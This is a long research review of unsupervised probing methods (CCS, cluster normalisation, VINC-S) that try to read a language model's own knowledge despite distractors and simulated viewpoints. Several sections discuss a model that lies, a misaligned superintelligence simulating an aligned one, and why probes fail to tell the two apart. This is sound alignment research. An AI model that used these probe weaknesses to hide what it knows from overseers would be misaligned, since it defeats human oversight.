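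The LIAR result may partly reflect the model's ignorance. Political leaning is usually apparent from a statement's wording, but its accuracy often depends on facts and dates that an 8-billion-parameter model may not know, and no method can elicit an answer the model doesn't have. Ignorance is much less of a problem for the news comments, because the explicit content is in the text. But explicit comments are often toxic too, and the paper doesn't say the two labels are uncorrelated. If they overlap, even a method that detected only explicit content would match the toxicity labels on many comments.

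### How a probe trained on correct labels can follow politics

The easy-to-hard probe's failure is the most informative because its training data were correctly labelled and contained no politics. CCS can settle on political leaning because any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy its loss. The easy-to-hard probe, by contrast, had to separate true from false number comparisons, so its direction must be related to truth.

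One possible explanation is variance. Suppose the difference between the halves of a contrast pair has two parts, ±1 for factual accuracy and ±5 for political leaning. The probe has learned a weight of 1 for accuracy and happens to have a weight of 0.3 for leaning. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so training on them doesn't push the leaning weight to zero. On political statements, accuracy then contributes ±1 to the score and leaning contributes ±1.5. Leaning therefore decides every answer, even though the probe gives accuracy more weight and was perfect on the easy number comparisons.

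If this is what happened, a distractor can mislead a probe in two ways. An unsupervised search can find the distractor instead of the intended feature, or the distractor can dominate the score of a supervised probe whose training data lacked it. Training on labels from the task itself would prevent both, but the methods are meant for tasks without such labels. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues likewise warned that training on easy examples works poorly when they differ enough from the hard ones.

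Prompting fails for a different reason. Zero-shot prompting learns no direction, so if its answers follow political leaning when the prompt asks for accuracy, the model itself is giving the wrong kind of answer. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions and may treat the claim as a loose cue for the topic. Bootstrapping then starts from those answers. Most of the failures therefore extend beyond label-free probes, but they may have different causes, and a better loss for CCS would address only some of them.

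### The model, the layer and the sign

Canavan and colleagues consider most of their datasets significantly more realistic than earlier tests. That is fair for the political statements and news comments, whose competing features occur naturally. The professor is less realistic because a coin toss makes him right half the time, whereas a real authority would usually be right. On real data, following the professor could even raise average accuracy, with the errors concentrated in cases where people are mistaken.

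Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and it is hard to predict how a larger or instruction-tuned model would do. ICM came closer to the performance of training on correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 8-billion one, which suggests that the right concept is easier to elicit from larger models. T5-FLAN-XXL had also resisted distractors better than the original T5. But the truth readings that reversed during a conversation reversed more strongly in larger versions of Gemma. The team also left out methods that fine-tune the model, although the ICM researchers had fine-tuned an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that matched its human-supervised counterpart on average.

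The team used labels to choose the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified maths problems, and to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe that maximised its AUC. Neither choice would be possible on a task without labelled answers. Choosing the layer this way tends to inflate accuracy on the unmodified problems, which makes any later loss look larger. This can't explain much of the loss with the professor, because it would also inflate the losses for punctuation and tense, which were small.

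For politics and news comments, the bias could go the other way. The ICM researchers found on their own benchmarks that CCS accuracy varies considerably between layers, and the best layer for judging maths may be a poor one for judging whether a comment is explicit. A probe at another layer might have done better. But someone without labels couldn't have found that layer, and the prompting methods, which don't require choosing a layer or a sign, failed on most of the same tests.

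## Proposed repairs and the defenders' replies

Two research groups have tried to repair unsupervised probing while keeping contrast pairs. One normalises smaller sets of questions separately to remove distractors, and the other looks for directions that give different wordings of a statement similar scores. Neither repair settles the larger disagreement over whether a probe could ever identify what the model itself takes to be true.

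### Normalising within clusters

The replication on six smaller models came from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, in which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation. It adds two steps before the usual normalisation:

1. For each question, average the activations of the two halves of the contrast pair, $\bar{\phi}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\right]$.
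2. Sort these averages into clusters of similar activations. The team used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, with at least five questions in each.
3. Within each cluster $c$, normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that $\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = (\phi(x_i^+) - \mu_c^+)/\sigma_c^+$, and likewise for the other half.
4. Train CCS or the top-component method on the result.

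The earlier "Banana" and "Shed" example shows the effect. Suppose each activation has four numbers, which represent the label, the inserted word, the XOR of the two, and whether the text labels the review correctly. The table leaves out the division by $\sigma_c$.

| Review and word | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | Average | Difference, ordinary normalisation | Difference, cluster normalisation |
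|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Banana | (4, 1, 2, 1) | (0, 1, −2, −1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Bad, Banana | (4, 1, 2, −1) | (0, 1, −2, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| Good, Shed | (4, −1, −2, 1) | (0, −1, 2, −1) | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −4, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Bad, Shed | (4, −1, −2, −1) | (0, −1, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −4, −2) | (0, 0, 0, −2) |

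With ordinary normalisation, the third number varies most, so the top component tracks the word. Averaging the two halves of each pair cancels the correct answer, because one half is true and the other false, but keeps the word, which both halves contain. The averages therefore form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. In the "Banana" cluster, the third number is 2 in every "positive" text and −2 in every "negative" text. Subtracting the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster removes these values and leaves only the answer.

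### When the clusters follow the answer instead

Shah had doubted that more normalisation could remove the unwanted XOR without also breaking the intended use of CCS. The distracting word and the review's sentiment are hard to tell apart because both are properties of the question and combine with the label in the same way. Cluster normalisation separates them only if the averages cluster by the word and not by the sentiment.

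That could go wrong, because a model that has just read a favorable review probably represents its sentiment whichever label follows. The sentiment would then survive the averaging too. If it dominated the averages, the clusters would separate favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. Every "positive" text in the favorable cluster would be true and every "negative" text false, so the subtraction would remove the difference between true and false texts and leave the "Banana" feature.

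Real clusters will be mixed. The earlier formula for a feature's variance, $q(1-q)$, applies within each cluster, so a cluster in which 90% of the texts end in "Banana" keeps 36% of the word's influence, and one with 90% good reviews keeps 36% of the answer's. The method helps when the clusters separate texts more by the distractor than by the answer.

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the average of each pair contains no information related to knowledge. They write that this seems true in practice but may need further investigation. Unbalanced data also doesn't always cause the damage that the formula predicts. In a separate test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on incorrect maths solutions. CCS and the top-component method did about as well as on balanced data, or better,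 which they call surprising. Training only on correct solutions made both methods significantly worse.

Even perfect clustering does not remove one unwanted feature, the XOR of the word with the text's *truth* (not its label). This XOR takes both values within each cluster, so the subtraction does not cancel it. It is a problem only if it stands out more than truth does.

### Results by model and dataset

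The main tests used layer 24 of Mistral-7B. The researchers applied cluster normalisation only to the training data and used ordinary normalisation on the held-out texts, because they wanted the probe to also work on texts from outside the clusters. The distractor was therefore still at full strength when they scored the probes.

| Accuracy on Mistral-7B (%) | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | Top component, ordinary | Top component, clustered | Logistic regression |
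|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, inserted words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews, Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalisation worked best on prompts with the inserted words, where the accuracy of both CCS and the top-component method rose from near chance to about 80%. Both remained well below logistic regression, and below the 86% accuracy of Mistral's own answers on prompts without the words. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved by 21 points and the top-component method by only one. The repair therefore doesn't work equally well for every unsupervised method, even with the same model and data.

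The team also tested the other five models at four depths. Averaged over all six models, cluster normalisation beat ordinary normalisation at every depth on the inserted words. It usually did better on Alice's opinion too, but by a smaller margin. Phi-2 was an exception. Its probes did worse after clustering at the layer three quarters of the way through the network, and the researchers suggest this may be because the model is less capable.

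They could not test the repair on Alice's dislike of capitalism, because on their smaller models ordinary CCS already named the correct topic.

### Wording and simulated knowledge

CommonClaim, the dataset in the last three rows, contains true and false claims, many of them meant to trick a model. The researchers used it to compare the plain, literal and professor prompts again. They also tried TruthfulQA, the original dataset, but thought many of its questions were ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much to support a conclusion.

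Clustering made almost no difference here. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distractors but does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They call this a critical limitation, since the aim is to elicit what the model knows.

The team's own results suggest another explanation for the effect of wording. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, so the plain prompt's activations contained about as much readable information about truth as the others. The top-component method still rose from 66% to 79%. This would happen if the instruction made truth stand out more without adding any knowledge, whether the model's own or a simulated professor's. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the team trained a separate supervised probe for each prompt, and probes with equal accuracy may point in different directions.

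### The 2026 trial

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on maths problems in which a professor agrees with one of two solutions. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top-component method. They did not run it on their other datasets, and they don't think it would have changed their conclusions.

The clusters may explain the difference from the "Banana" result. A word inserted at the very end of the text changes the recorded activation directly, so it can easily split the averages in two. Whether a professor's number matches the first or the second solution depends on comparing distant parts of the prompt, and may split the averages much less clearly than, say, the problem's length or subject. If each cluster contains equal numbers of both cases, the professor's influence remains intact. The published results compare only accuracies and don't show what the clusters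 had in common.

Cluster normalisation has worked against conspicuous distractors in film reviews but failed the one published trial on harder material. It needs no labels, and its user doesn't have to name the distractor in advance. But without labels, the user can't tell whether the clusters reflect a distractor or the answer.

### Adding paraphrases

EleutherAI, a research group that works mainly on open models, published *VINC-S* in 2024, after a team from the group and elsewhere had tried to make CCS more robust. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method adds paraphrase invariance, the idea that a consistent person should be about equally confident in two statements that mean the same thing.

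The method starts with several wordings of each statement and of its negation. For some direction, let $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ be the average positions of the statement's wordings and the negation's wordings. Let $W$ be the average spread *within* each set of wordings, added up for the two halves, and let $m_T$ and $m_F$ be the average positions of labelled true and false examples. VINC-S chooses the direction, among those of equal length, that maximises

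$$a\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar{u}) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar{v})\right] - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{u}, \bar{v}) - b\,W + d\,(m_T - m_F)^2$$

up to constant factors. The weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are set by hand. With $a = c$ and the other two at zero, this is the top-component method applied to the averaged wordings. Setting $d$ to zero leaves a method without labels, apart from the choice of sign. As in the eigenvalue method for contrast pairs, a direct calculation gives the best direction.

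Suppose three wordings of "Cats are mammals" score 2, 2 and 2 along one direction, and 4, 0 and 2 along another. Both sets average 2, but the second has a variance of about 2.7, which lowers the objective. A direction that depends on particular words should therefore score lower on the objective than one that depends on the meaning.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on Quirky Models, a benchmark of twelve tasks. Its models are fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contains "Alice" (unrelated to the film critic). The team trained the probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers with a uniform prompt template, the best VINC-S settings reached an AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the direction between the average true and average false examples, which uses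 labels, and 0.611 for the top-component baseline.

All the effects were small. The team wrote that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and the variance term mattered more than they had expected. Over all layers, the negation-consistency term did harm, though that property had motivated CCS. The differences may be small partly because the team scored every probe by taking the difference between the two halves and averaging over the paraphrases. This gave every method some of the benefit of negation consistency and paraphrase invariance, whatever it had learned in training.

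The team judged the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". They also noted that the probes read activations from texts with an answer appended, although the benchmark's models had not been fine-tuned on such texts. They still think paraphrase invariance may work better in more capable models.

EleutherAI reports no test with an inserted word or a stated opinion. Quirky Models does include a character who is wrong, but the training examples come from the truthful contexts, so Bob's errors are not available as a distractor during the search. It is possible to work out roughly what paraphrases could do in the earlier experiments:

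| Distractor | How the wordings vary | Would paraphrase invariance exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | Every wording of a question ends in the same word | No |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | The word changes at random between wordings of a question | Yes |
| A match between Alice's word and the answer | Some wordings say that she loved the film | Probably |
| Alice's opinion | Her view stays the same in every wording | No |

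Paraphrases can exclude a distractor only if it varies between them. Their writer can easily vary a known distractor, but an unknown one will vary mostly by luck.

### A short list of candidates

Burns, the lead author of the 2022 paper, never expected negation consistency to identify a model's beliefs unaided. He set out a longer plan in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). It concerns a hypothetical future model, GPT-n, that knows more than any human. Burns conceded that GPT-n would probably also represent "what a human would say", and that CCS might find this instead of what the model takes to be true. His argument that the problem is solvable has four parts:

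- GPT-n will consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features. It might be useful for the model to work out whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but not whether Bill Gates in particular would, unless the prompt asks.
- Researchers can list these features. After finding one, they search for another with a low loss that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
- One item on the list is whether the statement is actually true. Burns imagined one to three bits of uncertainty remaining at this stage, which means two to eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.
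- Unsupervised tests can identify the right one. On questions that only GPT-n can answer, the "human" feature should come out near 50/50 while the model's own is confident.

He also suggested a test for a harder case, in which GPT-n also represents what a misaligned AI would say. The test checks which candidate's activations best predict when the two candidates disagree. A liar has to keep track of its lies, so the liar's activations should predict the disagreements better.

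The Alice experiments don't contradict the first part of Burns's argument, because their prompts describe Alice, and Burns had said that describing a character would bring up an extra viewpoint. The second part is harder to defend. It relies on a low loss to keep the list of candidates short, but the theorems show that a probe for any yes-or-no property can have a low loss. The list could therefore contain features that are nobody's view of the truth, such as whether an answer is pleasant. The COPA results still give Burns some support, since the second direction on the list tracked plausibility. A search that continued past the first candidate would have found that direction, though only the labels showed which one it was.

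The 50/50 test requires probes that can express uncertainty, but the CCS loss pushes every output towards 0 or 1. In another of the 2026 tests, Canavan and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would give the political claims intermediate scores. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from within the maths questions, which is 50% if a method is equally confident about both kinds. Every method that didn't use labels for the task itself stayed below 60%. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture is unrealistic, and a value judgement isn't the same as a fact that humans don't know. But if methods like these can't show that a question has no answer, they are unlikely to show that a simulated human wouldn't know the answer.

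### Hundreds of viewpoints

In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben, a blogger who otherwise liked the method, disputed that a language model would have only three truth-like features. Language models are good at role-play, so Huben expected them to capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints. There might be hundreds of such features, one for a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist, one for a superhuman liberal and so on, which disagree in complicated and overlapping ways. Most of them might be wrong, and the probe that reads them has an error rate of 29%. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the other features, but wanted to see an experiment that showed it.

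It matters whether a model represents all these viewpoints at once or each one only when a prompt calls for it. Burns's claim is about what a model computes for an ordinary question, while the role-play skill Huben cites is mainly evidence of what a model can do when asked. Nobody has counted the viewpoints present in a model's activations.

Roger re-examined CCS and found that even untrained random probes did well on some of the easier datasets, so good accuracy on questions people can check doesn't narrow the list of candidates much. A random direction can do well just by overlapping with a single strong truth direction, though, so this result isn't evidence of many distinct viewpoints.

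Farquhar and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument about numbers. They expect the models behind superintelligent agents to simulate many other agents, and to represent what those agents know much as they represent their own knowledge. The simulated agents need not be human. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the proposition in question, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. Such a copy would pass any consistency test, and Burns's 50/50 test wouldn't exclude it either, since it would be confident on the hardest questions.

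They add that models can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, so there could be an enormous number of such agents. Some features may appear only with particular prompts, and the model's own knowledge may not appear with every prompt, which would undermine a search that assumes it is always on the list. They also doubt that a powerful model's beliefs would be as coherent as the method supposes, because even approximately coherent probabilities take a great deal of computation.

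They describe these as conceptual reasons for suspicion, without solid empirical evidence, and their failed political-stance experiment did not supply any.

### The DeepMind team's credences

In a poll published with the paper in December 2023, five of the six team members put more than 95% probability on the claim that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies. They put 70% on the same claim about the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. Both figures are judgements about usefulness, so someone could accept every experiment in the paper and still disagree with the second.

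They listed three things that would substantially change their minds:

- a demonstration, from the workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge;
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect that it will identify the agent's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features that a method has recovered.

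They found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but had tried and failed to think of a property that would exploit this. The last item is one of their main disagreements with Burns and his co-authors. They think the 2022 results give no evidence that CCS recovered the model's own knowledge rather than that of a simulated entity that usually agrees with the human labels.

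Neither repair meets any of these conditions. Cluster normalisation removes distracting features before the search but gives no reason to prefer the model's view over a character's. Paraphrase invariance doesn't favour the model's view either, because any consistent believer, including a character, would hold the same opinion when a claim is reworded.

### What can be said for the method

Burns had already disclaimed several of the things that critics later found missing. In his post, he wrote that the 2022 paper does not show that researchers can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that current models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense". He also admitted that the method sometimes does no better than chance and seems less consistent in models like GPT-J, which generate text one token at a time. He did claim that it was surprisingly accurate without labels,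 and that it might find a model's beliefs without a bias towards what humans would say. In a long review posted under his post after the DeepMind paper appeared, a reader judged that the results were "somewhat overstated" and that the original CCS was not especially promising. The reviewer still encouraged work in the area, and said that whether usable truth directions exist is a quantitative question for experiments to settle.

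Defenders can also object that the distractors were planted. Farquhar and colleagues, who had already warned about unnoticed patterns, reply that the researchers' own description of the problem may also encode a misunderstanding that a probe then picks up. Later results on sentiment in COPA and political leaning in LIAR support the warning about unnoticed patterns, since no one had planted either feature.

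Laurito and colleagues tried to repeat the anti-capitalist experiment and produced some of the best evidence in favor of unsupervised probes. The next table shows how often the models themselves gave the correct topic.

| Accuracy of the model's own answers (%) | Companies, default prompt | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, default prompt | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
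| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

On Mistral, the top-component method scored 100% on both groups with the anti-capitalist prompt. Most CCS probes were also accurate, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. As Burns had hoped, the probe stayed accurate even when the model's output was wrong. The researchers explain the difference from Chinchilla by saying that Alice's opinion isn't salient in a model of this size. But Mistral must have used her opinion somewhat, since its own answers on companies fell well below chance. The prompt asks what Alice says, so those answers aren't really mistakes, though the fall to 62% on other topics suggests some confusion too. Even so, the distractor changed the model's output without making the probe follow Alice's opinion.

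The dispute also depends on how much a method has to guarantee. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it has an incentive not to. A worst-case solution has to work on any model that training might produce, while an average-case solution only has to work on the models people build. Burns said from the start that he was taking the average-case approach and hoped to exploit structure that networks happen to have. Farquhar and colleagues think methods like CCS are unpromising in the worst case, and that the experiments provide no positive evidence for the average case. They later added a note to their post saying that labels are probably feasible in many average-case situations and are a good place to start.

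Researchers originally did without labels because labels have problems of their own. Burns warns in his post that training on human judgements rewards errors that people can't detect, and could also limit a superhuman system to claims that people can check. In a talk about the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, Varma explained that as systems improve, it becomes easier to measure how well they do a task than to know their reasons for doing it, and nobody has labels for the reasons.

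The 2026 tests directly compared unsupervised methods with probes trained on labels from an easy task, using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method got above an AUC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS could reach 0.75 with the 8B model if the training data were balanced. Labels from an easy task can therefore beat unsupervised methods on data with very few positive cases, but this depends on the model. The same kind of probe also followed political leaning on the LIAR dataset.

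### What Burns has replied

Huben worried that normalisation might leave traces of the appended word. Suppose a feature is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", except that it flips in 10% of texts. The "Yes" texts average 0.8, so subtracting the average leaves most of them at 0.2 and a few at −1.8. Most "No" texts end up at −0.2, so the sign still matches the appended word nine times out of ten. Burns replied by email that "it also empirically just seems like the method works", which satisfied Huben. But Levinstein and Herrmann later trained probes with a hidden layer on LLaMA 30B that learned to recognise the negation, so the worry was justified for at least some probes and data.

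Burns also commented on drafts of the DeepMind paper, according to its acknowledgements. He co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose method, ICM, no longer searches the activations for a direction.

### Whether a base model has a view of its own

One commenter on the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues argued that a base model such as Chinchilla has no separate "secret latent knowledge" for a probe to find, because it has only learned to predict text that people wrote and everything in it is a simulation of some human writer. The model might develop a view of its own later, when developers train it to play a consistent assistant. Until then, the closest thing would be something like the average opinion of all humans, before the model adjusts it to the context. The commenter would look for it about halfway through the layers.

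Burns had similarly guessed that the truth-like features of 2022 models corresponded very roughly to "what a human would say is true", and nothing more. If so, neither the experiments on Chinchilla nor the 2022 results can show whether CCS finds a model's own beliefs.

The objection doesn't excuse the failures, however. Whether a film review is positive doesn't depend on whose opinion the model simulates, and logistic regression could read the answer from the same activations. The objection also makes the long-term plan harder because, as the DeepMind team point out in a footnote, if a language model consists only of simulated characters, it is even less likely to store its own knowledge in a distinctive way. The suggestion about the middle layers has some indirect evidence against it, since every layer of Chinchilla that the team tried had the same problem with Alice.
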